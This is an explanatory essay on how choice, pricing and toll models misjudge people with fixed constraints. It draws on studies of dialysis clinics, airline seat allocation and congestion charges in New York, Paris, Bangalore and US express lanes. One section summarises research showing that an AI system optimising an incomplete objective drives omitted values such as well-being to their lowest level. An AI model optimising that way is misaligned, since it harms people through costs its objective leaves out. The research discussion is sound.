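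Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found a similar problem with attention in the comparisons that companies use to train language models, in which people say which of two answers is better. If people split evenly, the answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice. Xing proves that, in general, no statistical method can separate value, attention and default tendencies from records of these choices. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes one response, a robot that works out what its training examples left unclear and asks the person about it.

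### Telling a constraint from a taste

Economists have met the same problem in real markets. Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, studied more than 40,000 Californians starting kidney dialysis, which most patients need three times a week for several hours. A busy clinic may turn a new patient away, but the data show only where each patient ended up. A patient who travelled past the nearest clinic may have disliked it or been turned away.

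Agarwal and Somaini used two other facts to tell these cases apart. A clinic's distance from a patient's home affects how much the patient wants to go there but, they assume, not whether the clinic has room. How full a clinic is compared with its normal level affects whether it has room but not how much the patient wants to go there. Clinics took fewer new patients when they were unusually full, and patients traveled further when the clinics near them were full.

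By one estimate, a patient's first-choice clinic would accept them only 59.1% of the time. A model that ignored refusals made the largest clinics look like the most desirable ones. It also counted some of the refusals as differences in taste, so its estimate of the standard deviation of patients' individual tastes, measured in miles of travel, was 4.8 instead of 4.3. Adding a term for how full each clinic was, as if patients disliked busy clinics, did little to correct the estimates.

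Agarwal and Somaini also prove that both kinds of variation are necessary unless the analyst makes further assumptions about preferences or about how choice sets form. Even unlimited variation in distance is not enough, because different combinations of tastes and refusals could produce the same pattern of choices. A toll works like distance, since it changes how attractive a trip is without changing who can take it. So a city can't find out which drivers are unable to respond just by trying many different tolls.

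The system needs data from cases where people's options change but their preferences don't. A hospital that rotated its cleaners between 7:00 and 9:00 starts would provide such data. If the cleaner drives at 9:00 in the weeks when her shift allows it, the 7:00 trip was never worth $10 more to her.

The rotation would have to be unrelated to what the staff want. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Half the users of a delivery app prefer a sushi bar and half prefer a pizzeria. The app adds an expensive second sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. Among users who see the new restaurant, 90% order from the original sushi bar, compared with 10% of the others. The new listing didn't change anyone's order, but comparing the two groups suggests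 that it multiplied the sushi bar's share by nine.

Wang's method also uses how often the app showed each list. With this information, it estimates that between 45% and 50% of people would order from the sushi bar if everyone saw the longer list. The true figure is 50%. Data from several cities with different tastes can give an exact answer if the app uses the same rule in every city to decide who sees which list.

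A streaming service can deliberately vary the options it shows people, as *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) suggests, but a city can't randomly take away people's childcare. It could ask them about their constraints, although workers sometimes hide their limits from an employer.

Even with good data, the calculations can be hard. Agarwal and Somaini point out that 14 clinics allow 16,384 possible choice sets. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) avoids this problem by treating the options a person has chosen before as the ones available to them. That works well for the cleaner, but a commuter who has never bothered to try another route would seem to have no alternative either.

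Sometimes the reason for a choice doesn't affect how much a price increase hurts someone. If the toll rises from $10 to $12.50 and the cleaner keeps driving at 7:00, she is $2.50 a day worse off whether she has no alternative or just likes the early trip. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* proves more generally that if people consider the same options before and after a price change, demand alone is enough to calculate how the gains and losses are distributed. But if the higher price makes people stop considering some options, that calculation tends to understate their losses.

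The result requires knowing demand at the relevant prices, so it doesn't help a city decide whether to run a 6:15 bus that nobody has had a chance to ride.

### Mixed groups and small tests

Suppose there are still 600 drivers with fixed shifts and 400 with flexible plans, but each extra dollar of toll now makes 15% of the remaining flexible drivers leave. A $1 trial removes 60 of the 1,000 cars, or 6%. If the software models all drivers as alike, it will predict that each further dollar removes another 6% of the remaining cars.

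| Toll | Cars predicted | Actual cars |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 940 | 940 |
| $10 | 539 | 679 |
| $20 | 290 | 616 |

The prediction fails because the toll changes who is on the road. At the tenth dollar, only 2% of the remaining drivers leave, because most of the people who could leave already have, not because any individual driver has become less responsive.

The 6% figure is also wrong for groups with a different mix of people. If 95 of the 100 drivers on an early hospital shift have fixed hours, the software will predict that a $1 toll removes six cars, but the toll will remove fewer than one on average.

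Pooling unlike cases can even reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, most people correctly prefer answer A to B, A to C and B to C, but the standard model scores B above A. B's advantage over C is much easier to notice than A's advantage over C, so B beats C by a wider margin than A does, and the model scores B too high as a result.

Small price tests can also mislead because they move only people who were already close to switching. In a $1 trial, a driver who would switch for $3 looks the same as one who could never switch. Spanish households barely responded to small hourly differences in electricity prices but cut their peak use when daily price bands introduced larger differences. A large charge can also cause changes that a small trial doesn't reveal. A cleaner who tolerates a charge of $1 a day might quit her job if it rose to $15.

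Better statistics can't fully solve this problem. Agarwal and Somaini's method recovers preferences only over the range of distances and crowding in their data, and estimates beyond that range depend on assumptions.

### Retraining on the system's own results

Regularly retraining a bad model can make it worse if the system's own decisions affect the data. The best-known example comes from airlines, which hold back some seats from the cheap fare to sell to people who will pay full price.

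*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) describes a flight with 100 seats. Its fares, scaled up here, are $100 and $70. About 50 customers will buy only cheap tickets, 50 will pay full fare if no cheap tickets are left, and 50 will buy only full-fare tickets. They arrive in that order. The airline earns the most, about $9,650, by reserving 95 seats for full-fare tickets.

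The airline's model has no flexible customers, only 75 people who want cheap tickets and 75 who want full-fare ones. The airline therefore holds back 70 seats and earns about $9,100. The loss is fairly small for such a basic mistake.

The large loss comes when the airline keeps updating the model with its full-fare sales. Each extra cheap seat lets a flexible customer pay less, which lowers the count of full-fare sales. The lower count then seems to justify offering even more cheap seats. In ten simulated runs, the number of seats held back fell toward zero, which is the worst possible choice and brings in only about $7,100. The airline would have earned more if it had never updated its wrong model.

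The spiral can occur even if the airline also counts customers who arrive after the plane is full. The longer version of the work, published under the same title (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006), gives general conditions under which the spiral occurs.

A similar loop could create a constraint. Suppose a bus agency plans its early service using last year's passenger counts. Few people ride before 7:00, so it cuts the 6:15 bus, and the cleaner borrows money to buy a car. The next count shows even fewer early passengers, so the agency cuts the 6:45 as well. Its forecast that early workers would drive comes true because the agency cut their bus. Work quotas can keep rising in the same way when people skip breaks to keep up and the software treats their pace as normal.

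### Costs that the objective leaves out

A system that predicted everyone's behavior perfectly could still do harm if its objective left out something important. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the machine settles on a final outcome, everything missing from its objective ends up at the lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could reduce one of the missing things a little and use the freed resources to improve its score.

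Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system optimizes only the first two. Total value rises at first, so a short trial could look like a success, but it then falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being. The same thing happens whichever two goals the system optimizes.

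The lowest possible level isn't always terrible, and a law such as a cap on tolls can raise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the losses can grow without limit if both the harm from pushing any one thing further eventually outweighs the benefit and something missing from the objective can fall very far.

Suppose a toll system's objective includes only traffic and revenue, not how much money drivers have left or how much they sleep. Flexible drivers have some protection because the system loses their tolls if they leave. If the toll goes up for the cleaner and she keeps driving, the system records the same traffic and more revenue, so her loss counts as an improvement. The theorem doesn't distinguish between people who can respond and people who can't, but the harm is likely to accumulate among those who can't lower the system's score.

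Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The machine could hold everything outside its objective constant, or people could revise the objective regularly as conditions change. In their model, combining the two leads to the best possible outcome. But the people who revise the objective must be able to see what is getting worse.

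## How do road-pricing models treat people who cannot change when they travel?

In the earlier toll example, drivers chose only whether to use the road. Most rush-hour charges aim to change when people drive, so the models behind them must describe how people choose a travel time. The economist William Vickrey published the best-known of these, the bottleneck model, in 1969. *Inframarginal Travelers and Transportation Policy* (Hall, 2024) cites a count of 149 papers that used it between 2010 and 2019, more than triple the number in the previous decade.

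### A queue at a bottleneck

The model has one road into the city, with a narrow point that lets through a fixed number of cars per minute. When more cars than that arrive, they queue. Each driver has a desired arrival time and picks the actual time that minimizes

$$\text{cost} = \alpha \times \text{minutes queuing} + \beta \times \text{minutes early} + \gamma \times \text{minutes late}$$

*The Bottleneck Model* (Small, 2015) reports that in simulations, arriving a minute early is typically half as bad as a minute in the queue, and arriving a minute late is twice as bad. For example, a minute of queuing might cost a driver 20 cents, a minute early 10 cents and a minute late 40 cents. If 3,000 drivers all want to arrive at 8:00 and the road lets through 40 cars a minute, getting everyone through takes 75 minutes, so nearly all of them will be early or late.

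Traffic settles down when no driver can do better by switching to another time, so every arrival time must cost the same. The first and last drivers meet no queue. The first arrives at 7:00, an hour early, and the last at 8:15, a quarter of an hour late, which costs each of them $6. Arriving at exactly 8:00 must also cost $6, so the queue for that driver takes 30 minutes. A driver who arrives at 7:30 queues for 15 minutes, which costs $3, and is half an hour early, which costs another $3.

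The total cost is $18,000, half from queuing and half from arriving at the wrong time. Small notes that the split is always even in this basic version, so a city that measures only delays misses half the cost of congestion.

### Replacing the queue with a toll

Now suppose the city charges nothing at 7:00, raises the toll by 10 cents a minute until it reaches $6 at 8:00, then lowers it by 40 cents a minute until 8:15. At each moment the toll equals the value of the time a driver used to lose in the queue. The driver who arrives at 8:00 pays $6 and leaves home half an hour later than before. Cars pass the narrow point at the same times as before, but without queuing. The city collects $9,000 in tolls, which equals the total value of the time drivers used to lose.

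Every driver still bears a cost of $6, so nobody has gained or lost before the city spends the money. An equal refund would leave each driver $3 better off.

Drivers can gain even without a refund if queues reduce the number of cars that get through. Hall (2013), in *Pareto Improvements from Lexus Lanes*, describes two ways queues do this. Where lanes merge, a car that stops and then forces its way in leaves a gap in front of it. A long queue can also block exits for drivers who were not heading for the bottleneck. In most of the engineering studies Hall reviews, flow through a bottleneck fell by 2% to 16% once a queue formed.

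If the queue cuts the flow from 40 cars a minute to 36, the rush hour without a toll lasts 83 minutes and costs each driver $6.67. The toll restores the full flow and brings the cost back to $6, so everyone gains 67 cents before any refund. But in models where cars can go faster only if fewer of them get through each minute, the toll lengthens the rush hour, and identical drivers all lose until they get the revenue back.

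### Drivers who do not mind moving

In the example, arriving at 7:10 and arriving at 8:00 both cost $6, so a driver does not mind which time they get. The same is true of every driver and every time in the rush hour, so a planner can move anyone to another time without harming them. But moving the hospital cleaner with a 7:00 shift would do harm, because the cleaner is not indifferent between those times.

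Small calls the demand side the most clearly unrealistic part of the model, and finds it "curious" to assume that everyone wants to pass the bottleneck at the same moment. Vickrey let desired times vary. Later economists mostly dropped this variation because it complicated the mathematics and made little difference when drivers were otherwise alike, though it makes a large difference when some drivers are more flexible than others.

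Hall's 2024 paper adds inframarginal travelers to a road-pricing model. These are people who strictly prefer their current travel time, so a small change in price does not lead them to travel at a different time. They likely include factory, retail and construction workers with fixed start times, and parents who have to drop off a child at a set time. Hall estimates that they make up about half of all travelers. In a 2017 American survey, 57% of workers could not choose when they started work, and in a field experiment in Bangalore, a similar share of drivers did not respond to tolls.

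Someone with fairly flexible hours may also keep traveling at the same time if leaving at another time would save too little, so not everyone who does so is constrained.

### Why the standard model fits badly

Hall compared the standard model's predictions with travel times for 7.6 million pairs of origins and destinations in 41 cities. Under the usual assumptions about preferences, the model was wrong by about a factor of ten for essentially every pair, on the worst travel time, the length of the rush hour or some combination of the two.

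An earlier version, *Improving the fit of structural models of congestion* (Hall, 2017), shows the problem on California's State Route 91, a commuter highway near Los Angeles. The usual assumptions imply that before the peak, travel time should rise by 0.6 minutes for each minute later that a driver arrives, but over the steepest hour it rose by 0.25. When Hall set the model to match the worst delay, it predicted a rush hour of only 46 minutes. Matching the length of the rush hour instead made the predicted delays seven times too long and the estimated benefit of a toll 23 times too large.

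A modeler could make the model fit by assuming that everyone is very flexible, but then nobody in it would have even a moderately fixed schedule. Unreliable travel times don't explain the gap either. They would have to account for about half of the total cost of travel time, but existing estimates range from 15% to a third.

Hall's explanation is that the queue reflects only the preferences of people who adjust to it. Suppose that arriving ten minutes earlier saves 2.5 minutes of driving. An academic who can start work on arrival may take that trade. The cleaner, who finds ten minutes of waiting at the hospital about as bad as nine minutes in traffic, will still arrive on time, and the queue would grow at the same rate even if she hated waiting twice as much. In a model with only one kind of driver, that slow growth has to reflect everyone's preferences, which implies that cleaners hardly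 mind being early.

Because the toll is supposed to match the queue, a model that overestimates delays also recommends tolls that are too high. In three numerical examples, Hall finds that allowing for inframarginal travelers changes the highest toll by over 25% and reduces the welfare gain by over 15%. Part of the gain disappears because moving people who strictly prefer their current travel time harms them, and the standard model leaves out this harm.

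### Paying with money instead of time

Inframarginal travelers also make the distribution of gains and losses worse. A toll shifts the most popular travel times from the people most willing to sit in traffic to the people most willing to pay.

Suppose a two-lane highway can carry 80 cars a minute, but only 72 once a queue forms. For a little over two hours, 30 cleaners and 60 consultants want to arrive in each minute. Each minute of driving costs a cleaner 20 cents, and each minute she arrives early or late costs her 18 cents. For a consultant, these costs are $1 and 25 cents.

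Without a toll, the queue builds for 80 minutes and peaks at a 20-minute wait. The cleaners all arrive on time, and the consultants schedule their trips around them. If the city tolls both lanes, the consultants outbid the cleaners, 25 cents to 18. The rush hour gets shorter, but the toll climbs to $12.96. A cleaner who needs to arrive at the busiest moment can pay that or come up to 72 minutes early, which is just as bad for her.

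| Cost of a trip at the busiest time, before any refund | Cleaner | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| No toll | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Toll on both lanes | $12.96 | $12.96 |
| Toll on one lane | $3.79 | $18.95 |

The toll on both lanes raises an average of $6.48 per driver. Even if the city refunded all of it equally, this cleaner would be $2.48 a day worse off than with no toll.

Tolling only one lane avoids this. The tolled lane no longer has a queue, so it carries 40 cars a minute instead of 36, and the rush hour gets shorter for everyone. The free lane has room for all the cleaners at the times they want to travel. They still have to queue, but the longest wait is a minute shorter than before. Each cleaner gains only 21 cents, but she doesn't depend on a refund to get it.

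### State Route 91

Hall (2020), in *Can Tolling Help Everyone?*, estimated how tolls would affect actual drivers on State Route 91. The estimate required knowing how much people value their time, when they want to arrive and how inflexible their schedules are. Hall measured schedule inflexibility as β/α, the extra minutes of travel a person would accept to avoid being one minute early.

Hall used surveys of drivers to estimate the value of their travel time and their desired arrival times. In the 2013 draft, Hall valued an hour of travel at half of hourly household income. Hall inferred desired arrival times from drivers who could not choose when they arrived, since they arrived when they needed to.

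Road sensors then showed how long the trip took at each arrival time, and so what combinations of arrival time and delay drivers could choose from. Hall assumed that each driver picked the best combination, and looked for the spread of inflexibility that best reproduced the observed travel times. In the draft, inflexibility among the flexible drivers ranged from 0 to about 0.23, which means the least flexible of them would arrive ten minutes early to save about 2.3 minutes of driving.

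For drivers who stayed at their preferred time, the data give only a minimum for how bad being early is compared with sitting in traffic. The draft assumes that most of these drivers have a value close to 1, the highest the model allows. This assumption is cautious because it makes it harder to conclude that a toll helps everyone. But a value of 1 means that being early is no worse than sitting in traffic, which fits a worker who can wait in the staff room but not a father who can't leave home until a carer arrives.

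Hall estimates that tolling every lane would raise total welfare by $2,400 per road user per year, but some drivers would lose as much as $2,390, or about $9.56 per working day. Tolling half the lanes would raise welfare by $1,740 and leave nobody worse off, even before the state spent the revenue. *HOT Lanes* (Hall 2020), a presentation of the results, identifies the losers from tolling every lane as poor drivers with inflexible schedules. Keeping half the lanes free would therefore protect them but give up a little over a quarter of the total gain.

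### What the free lanes depend on

The tolled lanes have to attract people who would otherwise compete for the free ones. *Pareto improvements from Lexus Lanes* (Hall, 2018) shows that this happens if some drivers with a high value of time already travel at the peak, because they move to the tolled lanes and leave room in the others. If all 60 drivers a minute at the peak were cleaners and none were consultants, many of the cleaners would have to pay or change their times, because a single free lane carries only 36 a minute.

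For drivers to gain before any refund, queues must also reduce the flow of traffic. Hall's draft assumes a drop of 10%. Anderson and Davis (2018) dispute in *Does Hypercongestion Exist?* that congestion reduces flow. If they are right, tolling one lane in the example would leave the cleaner's cost at $4 and the consultant's at $20, and the only gain would be the revenue. The cleaner would still be much better off than with a toll on both lanes.

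A toll's effects also depend on whether the operator wants to keep traffic moving or raise revenue. Hall's toll varies through the rush hour to keep as many cars as possible moving. Small reports that the revenue-maximizing toll for an express lane is usually much higher than the efficient one. Such a toll could leave the express lane half empty and lengthen the queue beside it.

The draft's theory holds the number of drivers fixed. Hall acknowledges that faster trips could attract more rich drivers, and that if every lane had a toll, enough new drivers could join to make the rush hour longer than before.

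### Schedules that depend on other people's schedules

Hall's work suggests that standard models are too optimistic about tolls, but Fosgerau and Small (2014) argue in *Endogenous scheduling preferences and congestion* that these models are too pessimistic, because they treat people's preferred travel times as fixed for each person. Many people want to be at work at 9:00 because their colleagues and clients are there, and at home in the evening because their friends and family are free.

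In this model, people produce more per hour at work when a larger share of people are working, and they value an hour at home more when a larger share are at home. Nobody has a built-in desired arrival time, but commuters behave as if they did, because arriving very early means working alone and leaving home very late means being there after everyone else has gone.

When a toll removes a queue, commuters can stay home longer instead of waiting in traffic. Each person's extra time at home is more valuable because others are home longer too. An analyst who assumes fixed preferences counts the extra time but misses this added value. Fosgerau and Small show that such an analyst underestimates the toll's total benefit and, in most of their simulations, its direct benefit to travelers, who can be better off even before anyone spends the revenue.

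The argument helps explain people like the Singapore public relations executive who did not want to leave the office before everyone else. One person's refusal to change hours may be a poor guide to what would happen if the whole office changed together. The argument applies much less well to the cleaner, because Fosgerau and Small treat all workers as identical and rule out jobs with several shifts. Their model therefore has nobody whose employer needs them at an hour when most people are at home. The cleaner could still benefit indirectly if childcare centers, whose hours follow the normal working day, changed their opening times.

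### Tolls across Paris

A highway model also leaves out the option of taking a train. *The Welfare Consequences of Urban Traffic Regulations* (Durrmeyer and Martínez, 2024) models the morning trips of 15,470 people in the Paris region who had to get to work or school. Each person chooses a means of transport and a peak or off-peak departure, but some can travel in only one of the two periods.

The travel surveys had no question about fixed hours, so Durrmeyer and Martínez used a separate workforce survey to estimate how likely people in each occupation were to have flexible schedules. For people without flexible schedules, they used actual travel times in different occupations to infer whether those people had to travel at the peak or outside it. This is better than assuming that everyone can change when they travel, but it misses differences within an occupation, such as whether a particular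 nurse's manager allows flexible hours.

In the model, moderate peak-hour tolls raise total welfare, while driving bans always lower it, since a ban also stops people who have few alternatives. But every uniform toll or ban leaves travelers worse off on average before they get any revenue back, because faster roads don't fully compensate them. Only a small fraction of people gain, and middle-income travelers lose the most.

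A flat toll leaves travelers worse off than a ban that removes the same amount of traffic. The toll mainly deters people making short trips, so the city has to set it very high, and everyone who keeps driving pays it. A toll per kilometer works much better because it charges more for the long drives that cause the most congestion.

Hall found that travelers on State Route 91 would gain on average even without the toll revenue. Durrmeyer and Martínez suggest several reasons why their results differ from Hall's. They study a whole city, where speeds may improve less than on a highway, and their model has only two broad time periods, so it leaves out any benefit from people rearranging their trips within the peak. They also toll every road, whereas they describe Hall as tolling only some. That last difference can't be the whole explanation, because Hall estimates that drivers would gain an average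 of $1,080 a year even with a toll on every lane.

As a benchmark, Durrmeyer and Martínez also calculated a separate toll for each person. When the goal is total welfare, the best tolls are high for people who are likely to pay them, because the revenue counts as much as the travelers' losses. A cleaner with a fixed shift and no train to work is very likely to pay, so a planner with this goal would have reason to charge her more than a neighbor who could take the metro. When the goal is travelers' own welfare, the best policy sets prohibitive tolls for some people and lets others drive free, which can reduce traffic and leave travelers better off on average.

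## What happened when drivers were charged by place and time?

On January 5, 2025, New York became the first American city to charge drivers for entering its center. Car drivers with an electronic tag pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan below 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays, and $2.25 overnight. Two riverside highways are free. The charge doesn't vary with traffic, and it next rises in 2028, to $12. New York therefore sets the price and leaves the number of cars up to drivers, rather than having software adjust the price to meet a traffic target.

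### Speeds in and around Manhattan

Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, measured the toll's effects with anonymized Google Maps data. Because traffic also changes for other reasons, they used traffic in other large American cities to estimate how fast New York's would have moved without the toll. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, had found that average peak speeds in the zone rose 18% in the first two months, from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour. But traffic in most other cities was also faster that winter, so they credited the toll with a 15% increase.

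Over the longer period in the 2026 paper, the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, probably because some drivers came back once they learned that the roads were faster. Trips into the zone became 3.7% faster and trips out of it 6.2% faster. Trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4% to 1.9% faster because they shared roads with cars heading for Manhattan. The researchers detected no effect on fine-particle pollution, foot traffic or spending in shops and restaurants.

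Other measures look less favorable. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that speeds in the zone rose only 4% in 2025 by the state's before-and-after figures, while the city's measure of yellow taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles per hour, its lowest on record. These figures cover different vehicles and hours, and neither shows what would have happened without the toll.

### A small drop in traffic can be enough

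The governor's office said 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, 11% below a baseline based on earlier counts. By that estimate, 89 of every 100 expected vehicles still came in. The toll could have produced the same drop even if 80 of every 100 drivers had been unable to change their plans, as long as 11 of the other 20 stayed away.

A modest drop in traffic can raise speeds a lot if a road is close to the point where it jams. Removing a tenth of the cars from a nearly empty road changes little, and the same can be true of a road far past that point. The 2025 paper by Cook and colleagues compares two ways into Manhattan where the density of cars changed by a similar amount. Speeds rose by over 5 miles per hour more on the Queensboro Bridge than in the Holland Tunnel, because the bridge had been in the range of density where each extra car slows traffic the most.

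Traffic doesn't always speed up when fewer vehicles enter an area, though. SparkyData points out that the number of vehicles entering the core of Manhattan has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis slowed down through the 2010s. Speeds also depend on how far each vehicle drives inside the area and how much room it has.

Entries have continued to fall. From March to mid-September 2026, weekday entries were 3.4% lower than a year earlier. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and other for-hire cars rose by 2%. Some drivers may have needed a year to find another way to travel, as Illinois households needed time to respond to electricity prices. But the toll was the same in both years, so this comparison can't show that the toll caused the change.

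### Who gains and who pays in New York

A revised version of the 2025 paper estimates that drivers in the region gained at least $14.3 million a week, not counting anything the toll revenue pays for. Cook and colleagues attribute most of this to small time savings on the many trips that never enter the zone. The minimum gain can be estimated without knowing why people stopped driving in, because anyone who could have paid the $9 but gave up the trip can't have lost more than $9 a day.

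Drivers who kept paying did much less well. Before the toll, the average trip into the zone took 36 minutes. Driving 3.7% faster saves about 1.3 minutes on that trip, and if the trip home took as long, driving 6.2% faster saves another 2.1. So a typical driver who paid the toll saved about three and a half minutes a day, which is worth $9 only to someone who values an hour at about $160. The hospital cleaner would lose most of the $9, while someone driving across Queens saves a few seconds without paying.

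The speed gains were similar in richer and poorer neighborhoods. According to the Public Policy Institute's (2025) summary of the research, speeds rose at least as much in the poorest fifth of neighborhoods, where median household income is about $44,500, as in the richest fifth, where it is $182,000. But this finding describes streets and trips grouped by neighborhood. A faster street in a poor area also helps people from elsewhere who drive along it, and the toll cameras count vehicles without recording what drivers earn or when their shifts start.

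The evidence on who pays is better for London. Westling (2023), in *Congestion pricing impacts people differently depending on their income*, describes an analysis of British travel survey data by researchers at MIT. The top 40% of earners paid 60% of the revenue from London's charge and were more likely to keep driving into the zone. Many of the people who keep paying are therefore well off and may find the trip worth the price, but the other 40% of the revenue comes from people with lower incomes.

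In New York, opponents of the toll often talked about laborers who had to drive. Streetsblog NYC's *MTA will offer congestion pricing discounts for low income frequent drivers* (2023) cites Congressman Josh Gottheimer's example of an ironworker who started work too early to take public transit. The article casts doubt on the story and quotes a supporter of the toll who said that very few low-income drivers enter the tolled part of Manhattan. Both could be right, since a group can be a small share of traffic and still have no other way to get to work.

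The toll's hours are awkward for people on early shifts. A baker who arrives at 4:45 pays $2.25, but a cleaner due at 7:00 pays $9 unless she arrives before 5:00 and waits two hours. Low-income residents get half off after their first ten trips in a month. If the cleaner qualifies and drives in on 20 days, she pays $135 instead of $180. Someone who drives in twice a week makes too few trips to get the discount.

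Truck deliveries show how a discount can fail when someone else's schedule has to change too. Trucks pay a 75% lower toll overnight, but about 90% of New York City's goods still move in the middle of the day, according to Khalifeh (2026), in *Congestion pricing funds $5 million program for overnight truck deliveries in NYC*. A driver can't easily deliver to a shop at 2 a.m. if nobody is there to open it. The city has started using toll revenue to pay small businesses to change their delivery hours, and suggests they spend the money on alarms, cameras and quieter equipment.

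### An experiment in Bangalore

The New York studies measure total traffic, so they can't show how individual people responded. *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing* (Kreindler, 2024) used a phone app to follow 497 commuters in Bangalore who traveled by car, motorcycle or scooter.

Before the charges, most drivers looked flexible. The median commuter's departure time for work had a standard deviation of 29 minutes from day to day. But someone's departure time might vary because they have to be at the office at 9:00 on Monday and at a client's at 10:00 on Tuesday, and can't move either appointment. Kreindler shows that departure records alone can hardly distinguish this person from one who doesn't care when they arrive. Their responses to a price that varies by departure time can distinguish them, because the flexible person will change their departure time much more to avoid the charge.

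The first test charged people per kilometer. The rate rose over one hour, stayed at a maximum of 12 or 24 rupees for an hour and then fell over another hour, so people traveling near either end of the rush hour could save money by shifting their trips a few minutes. The second test charged a flat fee, usually 80 or 160 rupees, for driving through a circular area that Kreindler had placed on the person's usual route. Avoiding the area meant a detour of 3 to 14 minutes.

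People changed their departure times only slightly. Those who traveled before the morning peak left about three to four minutes earlier. At the higher rate, commuters shifted enough trips to cut their charges by 13%, while the lower rate had no clear effect. Commuters were much more willing to change their route. Use of the free detour rose by 27 percentage points, and some people kept taking it after the charge ended. Some of these people had already used a detour before the experiment, so habit explains their behavior better than ignorance of the other road.

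Kreindler estimates that commuters found arriving a minute early as bad as 0.9 minutes of driving. The standard model, which infers this number from how travel times build up before the peak, would have given about 0.15. Kreindler's estimate is imprecise, and the data are also consistent with commuters being far less flexible than it implies. They might also have paid little attention to the scheme. In a phone survey, around half of the people facing charges couldn't remember features of it, and Kreindler acknowledges that inattention is hard to separate from a strong dislike of changing plans.

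### Why the best charge in Bangalore gains so little

Kreindler then simulated the best possible charges for the whole city, with all the revenue returned to commuters. The average trip time fell from 37.5 minutes to 35. But arriving at less convenient times canceled about two-thirds of the benefit, leaving a gain of 8.9 rupees per commuter, or 2.3% of the total cost of the trip.

The gain is small mainly because of how Bangalore's roads respond to traffic. Delay there rises linearly with traffic density, with no sudden jam at the peak. An extra seven-kilometer trip adds 1.3 minutes to everyone else's combined driving time at 7:00 and 14.6 minutes at 9:00. If that added delay rises evenly between those times, a commuter who leaves at 8:56 instead of 9:00 saves other drivers less than half a minute combined. Moving the trip by two hours would save them much more, but few people will do that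 for a charge of this size.

The gain from charging drivers depends more on how delay rises with traffic than on how flexible the drivers are. When Kreindler assumed that delay rises faster as traffic builds up, as it does on the Queensboro Bridge, the gain increased from 2.3% to 11.6%. When he instead assumed that commuters minded arriving early only a quarter as much, it increased to just 3.6%. A planner who applied New York's results to Bangalore could therefore be badly wrong even with perfect information about drivers.

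People who usually travel at the peak save the most time, but they also pay the highest charges and end up worse off overall, whether the city shares the revenue equally or in proportion to trip length. Kreindler warns that stricter attempts to cap peak traffic could leave commuters worse off on average, for much the same reason that the 800-car target did more harm than the $5 toll.

### Toll lanes with changing prices

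Many American highways have express lanes beside free lanes, with an algorithm that resets the express toll every few minutes. On Interstate 405 near Seattle, the toll is reset every five minutes to keep the express lanes moving at 45 miles per hour or more at least 90% of the time. Cook and Li (2024), in *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, combined data on every toll payment there in 2019 with road sensor data, and estimated drivers' incomes from their neighborhoods and the price of their cars.

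Compared with a system in which all the lanes are free, the current tolls leave drivers $29,100 a day worse off during the morning commute but raise $37,600, so the net gain is $8,500 if all the revenue goes back to drivers. On that assumption, every income group gains, and the poorest quarter gains the most, about $5,000 a day.

Poorer drivers do well because of where they live. They tend to travel further on the highway, and the time saved grows faster with distance than the toll does. Richer drivers making short trips tend to lose. This pattern depends partly on the local geography and the pricing formula, so it may not hold on another highway.

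Most of the net gain, $6,900 of the $8,500, comes from having the option to pay. A worker who normally uses the free lanes can leave home a little later, knowing that on a bad morning the express lane will get them to work on time. This is valuable for people with fixed shifts, as long as they can afford the toll on the day they need it. They don't have this choice in New York, where every way into the zone costs $9.

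The tolls led some people to stop using the highway, but few moved to quieter hours. A controller designed on the assumption that higher peak prices spread out the rush hour would correctly predict an emptier express lane but be wrong about how drivers respond.

### Paying to avoid being late

Bento, Roth and Waxman (2020), in *The Value of Urgency*, studied similar lanes in Los Angeles. During the morning peak, drivers paid an average of $3.73 to save 4.3 minutes, or $52 an hour. People rarely value their commuting time that highly.

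The paper separates what drivers pay for each minute saved from a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the number of minutes. The data cover many trips by the same drivers in different traffic conditions, so the researchers could compare what each person paid for larger and smaller time savings. Drivers value the time itself at $8.19 an hour. The fixed amount averages $3.24 a trip, or 87% of what people are willing to pay. Bento and colleagues call it the value of urgency and explain it as the penalty for missing a deadline. A cleaner who loses an hour's pay for clocking in at 7:01 might pay $4 to save two minutes or ten, if either gets her there by 7:00.

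Partway through the study, the operator installed signs showing the expected time saving, and the estimated value of urgency went up. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that drivers overestimate how much time they will save. A more serious limitation is that the data include only people who used the express lanes, so they leave out anyone who was just as late but couldn't spare $4.

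The same person can respond strongly to the toll on Tuesday and hardly at all on Wednesday. If an accident has made hundreds of people late, a controller that relies on an average elasticity will overestimate how many of them will leave the express lane when the price rises. It will then collect the most from people on the mornings when being late would harm them most.

### When a higher toll attracts drivers

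A driver approaching an express lane can see the price but often not the traffic ahead. In *HOT or Not*, Janson and Levinson studied how this affects demand in Minneapolis, where an algorithm resets the toll every three minutes to between 25 cents and $8. The toll rises as the express lane fills, on the assumption that a higher price will keep solo drivers out. Carpools travel free.

In two years of records, use of the lane usually rose just after the toll did. The statistically significant elasticities were positive, between about 0.3 and 0.8. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because the algorithm raises the toll when traffic is increasing, and increasing traffic tends to keep increasing for the next three minutes.

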